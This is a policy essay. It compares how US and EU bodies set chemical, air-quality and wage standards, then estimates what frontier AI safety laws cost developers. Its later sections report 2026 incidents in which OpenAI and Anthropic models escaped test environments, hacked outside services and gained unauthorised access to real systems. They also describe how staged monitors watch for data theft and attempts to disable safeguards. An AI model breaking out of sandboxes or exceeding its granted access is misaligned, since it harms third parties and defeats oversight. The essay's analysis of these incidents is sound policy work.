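Exposure limits for chemicals have a different history. Despite its name, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association of workplace health specialists, traditionally from government agencies and universities. Since the 1940s, one of its committees has published a list of threshold limit values, the concentrations in the air that it believes nearly all workers can breathe every day without harm.

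When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing standards without the usual hearings. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 400 limits from the 1968 ACGIH list. This gave workers legal protection quickly, but the legal limits then stayed the same while ACGIH went on revising its own. The old limit of 500 ppm for vinyl chloride came from the 1968 list.

Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, argued that industry had shaped many of the limits. They found that unpublished information from companies had been important for 104 substances and was the only basis for 15 of them. They asked for copies of this information but mostly failed to get them. Employees of Dow and DuPont, whom the committee listed as consultants, had the main responsibility for drafting limits on chemicals their own companies made.

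ACGIH has always said that its values are guidelines for trained hygienists, and that governments shouldn't simply turn them into law. The company consultants had no vote. A manufacturer is often the only organisation that has studied how its chemical affects workers, so a committee that refused company data would have had no data on some substances. But none of this explains why outsiders couldn't read the data, and a committee can use a company's research without letting the company write the first draft.

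*But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) compared each limit with the harm and exposures reported in the studies that the committee had cited. The limits had little relation to how many workers had become ill, but they closely matched the exposures that were common in industry at the time. The committee seems to have chosen levels that firms could already achieve, whether or not anyone put pressure on it. This is stronger evidence than the list of consultants, because it concerns the limits themselves and not just the opportunity to influence them.

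### Benzene and the cost of proof

OSHA can replace an old limit only through a full rule-making procedure, and a 1980 Supreme Court ruling made doing so much harder. In 1978, OSHA had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as firms could feasibly achieve.

The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. In the main opinion, Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA must first show that workers face a significant risk under the existing limit. He said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant. OSHA has since used one death per thousand workers over a working lifetime as its guide to what counts as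 significant.

The risk from benzene was far above that guide. OSHA later estimated 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every thousand workers who spent their careers at 10 ppm, and 10 at 1 ppm. It brought back the 1 ppm limit in 1987. Nicholson and Landrigan (1989) estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. The Court's demand for evidence was reasonable, since it prevents an agency from spending large sums on trivial risks, but in this case the evidence supported the original limit and the delay harmed workers.

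In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court ruled that OSHA has to show that the industry can meet a limit without ruin, but not that the limit's benefits exceed its costs. The agency therefore needs a study of what firms can do and afford as well as one of the risk, and companies can challenge both in court.

OSHA tried to catch up all at once in 1989, when it tightened 212 of the old limits and added 164 new ones, mostly by adopting newer ACGIH values. Industry groups sued over limits they thought were too strict, and unions sued over others they thought were too lax. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all 376, because OSHA hadn't shown for each substance that the risk was significant and the new limit feasible. The 1971 limits came back into force.

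Since then OSHA has had to proceed one substance at a time. The Government Accountability Office (2012), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA's safety and health standards took more than seven years on average, and one took 19. At seven years each, an agency working on ten limits at once would need 280 years to revise 400. In 2014 OSHA said that 95 percent of its limits had not changed since 1971. It warns employers that many are out of date and advises them to consult the newer ACGIH values, which the law does not require them to follow.

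### The European procedure

The European Union separates the scientific assessment from the negotiation over the limit. The European Commission first asks scientists what level would protect health. Since 2019, these scientists have come from the Committee for Risk Assessment at the European Chemicals Agency. Their opinion then goes to the Advisory Committee on Safety and Health at Work, which has one government, one employer and one union representative from every member country. This committee considers what firms can achieve and what it would cost. For carcinogens, the Commission then proposes a binding limit, which the European Parliament and national governments must approve.

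For benzene, the two steps produced different limits. In 2018 the scientists recommended 0.05 ppm. The employers, unions and governments settled on 0.2 ppm, four times as high, which became the legal limit in April 2026 after two years at 0.5 ppm. Anyone can compare the two figures and see how much protection the negotiators gave up for feasibility. ACGIH, by contrast, presented its values as judgments about health, so nobody could see that they tracked what industry was already doing. The European compromise is one-fifth of the American limit of 1 ppm.

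The procedure doesn't guarantee regular revision, however. Until 2017 the EU's directive on carcinogens contained exposure limits only for benzene, vinyl chloride and hardwood dust. The EU set its limit for lead in 1982 and didn't tighten it until 2024. EU officials have to decide to begin each review, and for many years they gave carcinogens little priority. For other chemicals the EU often sets only an indicative limit, which each country must take into account but doesn't have to copy.

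### Air quality advice without regard to cost

The US Clean Air Act prescribes the process even more tightly, at least on paper. EPA must review its national limits for six common air pollutants, including ozone, lead and fine particles, every five years. The head of EPA appoints all seven members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises the agency. The law requires them to include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency.

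The law requires the limit to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that regulators may not consider cost when setting it. States can still consider cost when they decide how to meet the limit, for example when choosing which factories must cut their emissions most.

If EPA proposes something that differs in an important way from the committee's advice, it must explain why. In 2006 and 2008 it chose weaker limits than the committee had advised, while its decisions in 2020 and 2024 matched what most members wanted:

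| Review | What the committee advised | What EPA decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, 2006 | 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre | Kept the limit at 15 |
| Ozone, 2008 | 60 to 70 parts per billion | 75 |
| Fine particles, 2020 | Most members: keep the limit at 12 micrograms | Kept it at 12 |
| Fine particles, 2024 | Most members: 8 to 10 micrograms | 9 |

The duty to explain has had some effect. In 2009 a federal court sent the 2006 decision on fine particles back to EPA because the agency hadn't adequately justified it, and in 2012 EPA lowered the limit to 12. The five-year deadline has worked less well. EPA didn't change its 1978 limit for lead until 2008, when a court deadline forced it to act. The new limit was ten times as strict.

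In 2020 EPA agreed with most members of its advisory committee to keep the limit at 12 micrograms, but only after it had changed the committee's membership. In 2017 the agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees. This excluded many university researchers but not consultants who worked for industry, and courts struck the policy down in 2020. In 2018 EPA also dismissed a panel of about 20 specialists who were helping with the review of fine particles. The dismissed specialists met anyway in 2019 and recommended lowering the limit to between 8 and 10 micrograms.

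The Biden administration dismissed every member in 2021 and appointed a new committee. Most of the new members recommended 8 to 10 micrograms, the same range as the dismissed panel. Some new studies had appeared since, but the panel had reached that range without them, so the change of members probably mattered more than the new evidence. The second Trump administration dismissed the whole new committee in January 2025. That November, EPA asked a federal court to strike down the limit of 9 micrograms.

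When cost is excluded from the decision, a company that finds a limit too expensive still has reason to argue that the science is weak, or that other scientists should judge it. In the Low Pay Commission, employers can openly say that a rate is too high for them, and the unions can answer. This may be one reason successive British governments have argued about the commission's instructions but not interfered with its membership.

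### Caution, capture and deadlock

The procedures differ on several points that affect how the required level changes over time:

| | Low Pay Commission | ACGIH and OSHA | EU exposure limits | Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | Employers, trade unionists and independent experts | Workplace health specialists at ACGIH; no standing committee sets OSHA's limits | Scientists first, then governments, employers and unions | Seven members, mostly scientists |
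| May cost count? | Yes | Officially not at ACGIH; at OSHA, only as feasibility | Yes, at the second step | No |
| How often is the level reviewed? | Every year | ACGIH publishes a list yearly; OSHA has no timetable | When the Commission starts a review | Every five years by law, often later |
| What leads to a change? | New data on pay and jobs, and evidence from both sides | At OSHA, proof of significant risk for each substance | A new scientific opinion and a negotiated figure | New health studies, sometimes a court order |
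| Must the government answer? | It announces a decision each year and usually accepts | OSHA can ignore ACGIH | The Commission decides what to propose | EPA must explain important differences |

Advisory bodies can be too cautious when they recommend only what they already have evidence for. The Low Pay Commission began with a rate that few firms would struggle to pay, and ACGIH kept its limits close to existing exposures. The commission could correct its caution because it reviewed the rate every year using new research, but the larger increases still required a government target. A committee that sets chemical limits has less evidence to learn from, because cancer can take decades to appear, while a fall in employment may show up within months.

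Capture, in which an interest group gains control of the body meant to regulate it, is a greater danger when members' interests are hidden. Castleman and Ziem complained most strongly about company employees drafting limits from data that nobody else could see. The Low Pay Commission includes employers by design, but unions have as many seats, and each member's affiliation is public. This balance requires two organised sides. Workers have unions, but people who breathe polluted air or might suffer in a rare accident seldom have a comparable organisation to speak for them. A government can also capture a committee, as the repeated dismissals at EPA show. The legal requirements for members' qualifications didn't prevent this, because one official appoints all seven members.

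Deadlock has been worst at OSHA. Even when its scientists agreed that a limit was out of date, they could lack the time and money to replace it. The burden of proof falls on the agency, and the old limit stays in force until the agency succeeds, so companies that already meet that limit have little reason to help. A minimum wage, in contrast, loses value as prices rise if it stays the same, so unions need a regular decision, and employers benefit from one that follows proper consultation.

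The Low Pay Commission also has a much simpler job than OSHA. It sets a handful of wage rates, all in pounds per hour, while OSHA is responsible for hundreds of chemicals that harm people in different ways. The commission's procedure might work less well if it had to repeat its visits, research and bargaining for every chemical. The EU's experience supports this, since its committees of employers and unions still left many carcinogens without a limit for decades. A yearly timetable is easiest to keep when the body has few decisions to make and both sides prefer a new decision to the old one.

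## Estimates of what frontier AI safety rules cost

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to pay for an independent safety audit every year. These audits have no established price because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out, there is no independent private market yet for checking these companies. The other duties in the new AI laws are easier to price because they mostly require staff to test models and write reports. But published estimates range from less than 0.1 percent of what a model costs to 17 percent, and the 17 percent figure is for a different kind of company.

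### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. It has extra rules for the most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The governor amended it to bring it closer to California's law (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, but developers have another year before they need a safety framework and an auditor (Davis Wright Tremaine,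 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must have an audit, and neither California nor New York requires one (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Some of these duties cost about the same however many models a company releases, while others come back with each model:

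| Duty | Where it applies | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, with regular updates | All four laws | Mostly fixed |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois | Mostly fixed |
| Yearly independent audit | Illinois | Mostly fixed, but higher if there is more to inspect |
| Risk assessment and published report | All four laws | Each new or substantially changed model |
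| Incident reports | All four laws | Each incident |

Developers have some control over the costs that depend on the number of models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a company's framework has to explain how the company decides that a model has changed substantially. A company that sets a high threshold for substantial change will write fewer reports. The cost of incident reports is even harder to predict, because lawyers disagree about what counts as an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that this uncertainty may be one reason OpenAI didn't report an incident in May 2026.

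Adding up separate estimates for each law would count much of the work twice. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised, so one framework can probably cover all three with small changes. CSIS found that the state laws mostly mirror what companies already did, which makes the audit the clearest new cost.

According to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*, a federal bill known as GAAIA would override state rules on developing AI models but impose its own reporting duties and audits by private companies.

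### A small share of a very large investment

The most direct estimate for leading models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo that the AI policy non-profit The Future Society published while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It used the European Parliament's draft, which was stricter on general-purpose models than the other versions then under discussion.

The Future Society estimated that OpenAI had to invest €457 million to build GPT-4, including €289 million for chips, €124 million for other hardware, €41 million for staff and €2 million for electricity. It then added up three compliance costs. The first was the pay of five extra people to test the model for at least three months, each on a San Francisco salary of €200,000 to €425,000 a year. The second was the fees of outside evaluators. The third was €360,000 for technical documents and a quality management system,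 which is the set of procedures and records a company uses to check its own work.

| Operations used in training | Investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61m | €0.82m | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234m | €0.98m | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | €457m | €1.03m | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993m | €1.41m | 0.07% |

The share falls steeply because The Future Society assumed that a model with ten times the compute takes only a third longer to test. Between the first row and the last, the investment grows 33-fold while the compliance cost less than doubles. If more capable models bring new dangers that need new tests, the cost could rise much faster.

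The memo also compares the cost of compliance with the full price of the hardware, although a company can use the same chips to train later models and serve customers. The Future Society defends this by arguing that raising the capital is the real obstacle for developers. If only a quarter of the hardware cost is attributed to GPT-4, the investment falls to about €147 million and the compliance share rises to 0.7 percent, which is three times the published figure but still small.

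The amount for outside evaluators, about €161,000 for GPT-4, is the weakest part of the estimate. Universities and non-profits were doing this work at the time, and their prices didn't reflect what a commercial firm would need to charge. The Future Society therefore relied on conversations with experts and on costs in comparable regulated industries. It also had a reason to prefer low figures, because it wanted stricter rules and used its results to argue for them. However, several of its assumptions raise the estimated cost.

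Even if the true cost were ten times the memo's estimate, it would be about 2 percent of the investment in GPT-4. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the same error would raise the cost to more than 10 percent of the investment. The memo is therefore fairly good evidence that the largest developers can afford testing and paperwork, but much weaker evidence about smaller ones. Its estimate doesn't include the revenue a company loses if it has to release a model later.

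### Where the 17 percent came from

The 17 percent figure comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), a report for the European Commission. For each of five proposed requirements, the study estimated how long the necessary tasks would take and what the staff time would cost. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy.

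The research institute CEPS, which led the work, later explained the figure's limits in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The figure applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students or decides who gets a place at a school. The researchers assumed these would be 10 percent of all AI systems. A company would face the full 17 percent only if it had previously met none of the requirements. A company that already tested its software for accuracy, for example, would pay less.

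The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years, including €10.9 billion in 2025. CEPS thinks the Center produced these figures by multiplying a high forecast of all European AI investment by 17 percent. Renda and colleagues' own forecast for 2025 was about €1.5 billion, even including the cost of official product assessments.

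Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's report, said that his figure included quality management systems, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission officials thought counting them would be misleading, because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system. This is again a disagreement about the baseline. Mueller also said that much depends on the share of systems that count as high-risk, which is a fair point because nobody could observe it before the law took effect.

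Later sources cite the 17 percent figure without most of its qualifications. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* presented it as a share of total AI investment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes it as an increase of up to 17 percent in the development costs of "affected AI efforts", and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) gives it as up to 17 percent of an AI system's total expense. "Up to" is correct, but readers can't tell that the maximum is for a company that starts out meeting none of the requirements.

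The 17 percent figure also wasn't estimated for frontier developers. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so the researchers estimated the cost of meeting different requirements for other products. Applied to GPT-4, it would come to €78 million, about 75 times The Future Society's estimate.

Percentages are a poor way to scale up these costs, because documents for a product worth ten times as much don't take ten times as long to write. An analysis on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform estimated a small firm's compliance cost at €301,200 by one method, but at about €4 million when it calculated the cost as a share of the AI's market value.

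In other respects Renda and colleagues' estimates may be too low. They valued staff time at €32 an hour, or €62,400 a year, which is less than a third of the lowest salary in The Future Society's memo. Most of the experts at their workshop thought this was too little for AI specialists, and Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, agreed. The experts also expected testing to cost more than the assumed €10,000, at least at first, because there was no common procedure for testing AI. The researchers acknowledged that companies would lose sales while waiting for approval, but didn't estimate how much.

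### Asking chatbots for an estimate

American officials have made few forecasts of what AI rules cost, so Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, looked at forecasts for related rules. One such rule, under California's privacy law, requires businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal information. Economists working for the state expected this to take each business 120 hours in the first year, which comes to $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour.

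In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) suspected that such forecasts were too low. He asked each of three chatbots to act as a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate how many hours the work would take. He repeated this for a California rule on automated decisions and for a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

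| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Reports on powerful AI models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart thinks these answers suggest that officials systematically underestimate how much work the rules take. The evidence for this is weak for the first year, because ChatGPT's range for the risk assessments includes the official figure and its answer for the federal rule is below the official one. The chatbots' answers agree more closely for later years, when all three are above the official estimates for both California rules.

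More importantly, nobody has checked the chatbots' answers against the hours companies actually worked. A chatbot can produce a plausible list of tasks, but it has no records from companies that have complied with a new rule. Its estimates may also be too high if much of its training data is industry comment on regulation. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a check on the official estimates.

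His doubts about official forecasts have better support in a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 paperwork estimates, which he cites. The review found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Forecasts for older safety rules also missed badly in both directions.

The federal rule was the only one in Rinehart's test that concerned frontier developers, and it would be cheap even by the highest estimate in the test. Officials expected it to take 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies. If each company needed 1,140 hours, as Claude estimated, and lawyers did all the work at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed, each would pay about $115,000. But the head of a payments company told a trade publication that the cost could be $570,000 to $815,500 a year, and trade groups told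 the Commerce Department that 5,000 hours was far too low.

### What an audit might cost

No frontier developer appears to have published an audited figure for what it spends to comply with these laws. The audits Illinois will require have no record of prices either, because none have been done yet. GAAIA would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. But that money would fund a government agency with several jobs, including supervising private auditors, so it is a poor basis for estimating what developers would pay.

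One public price for related work comes from the standards company BSI (2025), which assesses products under the EU AI Act and charges €545 for each extra hour of work on changing a certificate. Renda and colleagues had assumed €400 an hour for an official reviewer. At BSI's rate, the €161,000 that The Future Society allowed for outside evaluation of GPT-4 would buy about 295 hours, or a little over seven weeks of one person's time.

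That is very little for the audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends, which would cover the whole company and not only its models. Auditors would look inside the models, study how the company trains them and divides its computing power, read its records of safety decisions and interview staff. A team of ten working for 12 weeks at BSI's rate would cost about €2.6 million, which is 16 times The Future Society's figure but about 0.6 percent of the investment in GPT-4. The team size is a guess, and specialists who understand frontier models may charge far more than BSI.

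The cost of an audit will also depend on how certain the auditors have to be. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two aren't yet technically feasible, so nobody can sensibly estimate their cost. A yearly audit may not be enough, because AI systems change constantly and a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If auditors have to return whenever a model changes, the cost will rise with the number of changes instead of being mostly fixed.

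Without real figures, an invented example can at least show how much the size of the company matters. Assume that a developer spends $5 million a year on its framework, its audit and other fixed duties, plus $3 million for each model it releases:

| Yearly revenue | One model a year ($8m) | Five models a year ($20m) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1.6% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.16% | 0.4% |
| $65 billion | 0.01% | 0.03% |

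A $20 million programme would be a serious expense for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold, especially if it makes no profit. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, the same programme would cost less than three hours' revenue. A newcomer could therefore be right to complain that the rules are expensive, while the same complaint from the market leader would be implausible. The threshold protects companies well below it, but gives those just below it a reason to delay growth or book revenue later.

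Companies may also spend less than full compliance requires. The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that cared only about money might skip a $20 million programme and risk the fine, although it could also face several fines at once and damage to its reputation. Observers could later mistake low spending for low compliance costs, as with OSHA's rules on lead and coke oven fumes.

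### Can AI do the compliance work?

Unlike plastics makers, frontier developers may be able to use their own product to do some of the work that safety rules require. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI systems will increasingly be able to test other models, look for weaknesses in them, write the required reports, watch for incidents and correspond with regulators. If so, the cost of meeting a given rule should fall as AI improves. A forecast based on today's staff hours would then be too high, as many older forecasts were because they were based on the compliance methods in use at the time.

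The paper, written by two people who generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, proposes using this to decide when a rule takes effect. Congress could pass a rule now that starts only once a tool exists that makes compliance cheap. In the paper's example, companies would have to check whether a model makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a dangerous pathogen. The rule would begin a month after the government found a tool that has false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent, costs at most $10,000 per model and is available to every company.

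This would protect small developers better than a revenue threshold does, because it limits the cost itself and not only who has to pay it. But models could learn to help with pathogens before anyone builds a good enough tool to detect this ability, and the rule would then start too late. The paper acknowledges this risk and says the choice depends on whether lawmakers are more afraid of regulating too early or too late. A company that opposed the rule would also have little reason to help build the tool.

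Some of the work can't be automated. The paper's examples are guarding a data centre, having people attack a model in ways that automated tests might miss, and waiting periods. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model, better software doesn't shorten the wait.

The Future Society's figures for GPT-4 give a rough idea of the compliance costs that would remain if AI did some of the work. Suppose AI cut the cost of documents by 90 percent and the cost of internal testing by half, but did not reduce the cost of outside evaluation. The total would fall from €1.03 million to about €450,000, and outside evaluation's share would rise from 16 to 36 percent. If a €2.6 million audit replaced the €161,000 outside evaluation, the same savings would reduce the total by only about a sixth.

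Audits are hard to automate because auditors need information that the company would rather keep secret, and have to judge whether to believe it. Software can compare thousands of test results with what a company has published, but it is less suited to interviewing an engineer who thinks managers ignored a warning. Marino and Lane expect compliance to become largely automatic, but concede that checking facts about an AI system without direct access to it is still an unsolved problem. An automated inspector given false or incomplete data may wrongly approve a dangerous system.

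An auditor who relies on AI also has to trust the AI, which may come from the company under audit or one of its competitors. Brundage and colleagues still think AI could help by reading documents that are too sensitive to hand over and summarizing them for the auditors. This might save time and make companies more willing to open their records, but someone independent would have to check that the summary left out nothing important.

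## What frontier AI developers have done so far

California's S.B. 53 has applied to the largest AI developers since January 2026, so their conduct under a safety law can now be compared with their earlier warnings. But the strongest warnings were about S.B. 1047, the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that it would burden start-ups.

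### Warnings about a different law

No frontier developer appears to have left California or withheld a model because of S.B. 53. OpenAI released a new version of its most advanced model, Astra, in November 2026. This doesn't show that the warnings of 2024 were wrong, because they were about S.B. 1047, a very different bill. S.B. 1047 would have covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power, as well as developers. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which CSIS calls one of the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement.

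Legislators also weakened S.B. 53 before passing it, which Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes to tech industry lobbying. They added a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. The plastics industry's lawyer similarly defended the industry's warnings about vinyl chloride by saying they concerned a stricter rule than the one that took effect.

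Much of what S.B. 53 requires was also common practice already. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025, a month before the law took effect. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government power to check what they claim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policies. A company that already had a safety policy therefore had little reason to leave.

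The warnings about S.B. 1047 may still be properly tested. In September 2026 California's governor signed an executive order that raises the possibility of a government-verified "kill switch" for AI and of independent inspectors inside frontier AI companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### Changing positions

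OpenAI's position has changed more than once. In 2023 it called for a licensing system for powerful models, and a year later it opposed S.B. 1047. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had said it would make sense to pace AI development.

Anthropic has moved furthest towards strict regulation. In 2025 it proposed a transparency law for the largest developers, and CSIS noted with some surprise that the proposal didn't even require them to protect their models from theft. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments and independent tests, with regulators able to block a model's release, training and use inside the company. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу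 обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that he also wants mandatory pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of AI.

Google and Meta have changed less visibly. Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused to. In 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to let a US government agency test its models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. CSIS doesn't list Meta among the companies with such an agreement. All four companies signed the voluntary White House accord in September. *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, describes the approach that AI executives endorsed at the White House meeting as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

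A company that has decided to be careful has good reason to want rules that make its competitors careful too, as DuPont did when it supported a treaty on CFCs. Amodei's proposals would make other developers bear costs that Anthropic has already accepted. Someone who believed the danger was real would propose the same thing, so the proposals don't show that he is insincere.

### Election money

People connected with the two companies have also paid for opposite sides of a political fight. Much of the money went through super PACs, which are American groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks compare as follows:

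| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
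| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* cites a tracker that counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs, so the totals depend on what one includes. The success rates aren't comparable either, because Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway.

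Brockman's donations are personal, so they are weak evidence of OpenAI's position. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns. In September 2026 he withdrew a further $25 million meant for Leading the Future's network, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

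This looks more like a change of tactics than acceptance of regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs were changing their methods because voters of both parties had turned against them. Donors who stop spending because it isn't working may still dislike the law as much as before.

The sums also suggest the cost of paperwork wasn't the main concern. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores in one primary, several times what The Future Society estimated it would cost to test and document GPT-4. The donors invest in many companies, so they could still have been trying to save money across all of them. But it seems more likely that they feared stricter laws later, or different rules in every state.

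### What safety measures cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most useful cost figure a developer has disclosed. The company now uses automated monitors to watch what its models do during training and tests. It estimates that the monitors use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models they watch, though the share varies a lot between tasks.

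The monitoring works in stages to keep this cost down. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which use much more compute. Those systems examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of violations such as data theft or attempts to disable safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Better detectors would reduce the cost by raising fewer false alarms, but a single estimate can't show whether this is happening.

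Unlike paperwork, monitoring doesn't become a smaller burden as a company grows, because the compute it needs rises with the amount of work monitored. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, a developer that monitors a quarter of its computing needs another 5 percent of its original total. A company with ten times the compute, monitoring the same share, would need ten times as much for monitoring.

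Staff time is another large cost. In August 2026 Anthropic assigned 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. At the salaries The Future Society assumed (€200,000 to €425,000 a year), they would cost €30 million to €64 million a year. Anthropic already employed them, so it may not pay more in wages, but it loses the work they would have done on products. In November it announced that it was moving over 100 more employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work.

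Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Amodei said other companies were finding them on a similar scale. Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which its Claude models help write. AI may therefore reduce the cost of making AI secure, but Anthropic hasn't said how much time using Claude saves.

None of this spending is strictly a compliance cost if the companies would have done the work without a rule, and they have strong reasons to prevent break-ins and the theft of their models. If a later law requires the same measures, it will add little to the costs of companies that already have them. It could still be expensive for a competitor that doesn't, as Dow's preferred limit on vinyl chloride would have been.

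### The pauses of 2026

Safety measures can also delay a developer's work, as they did for several developers in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much money they had cost.

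OpenAI took the measures partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company says the measures were part of a broader tightening of its standards as its models become more capable.

Similarly, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported a fourth (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The company blamed both poor security and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It then halted some of its reinforcement learning (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

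These are the main pauses and delays at the two companies, and how each ended:

| What the company stopped | For how long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, in the summer | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The company started the run |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, in August | The tests resumed under stricter rules |
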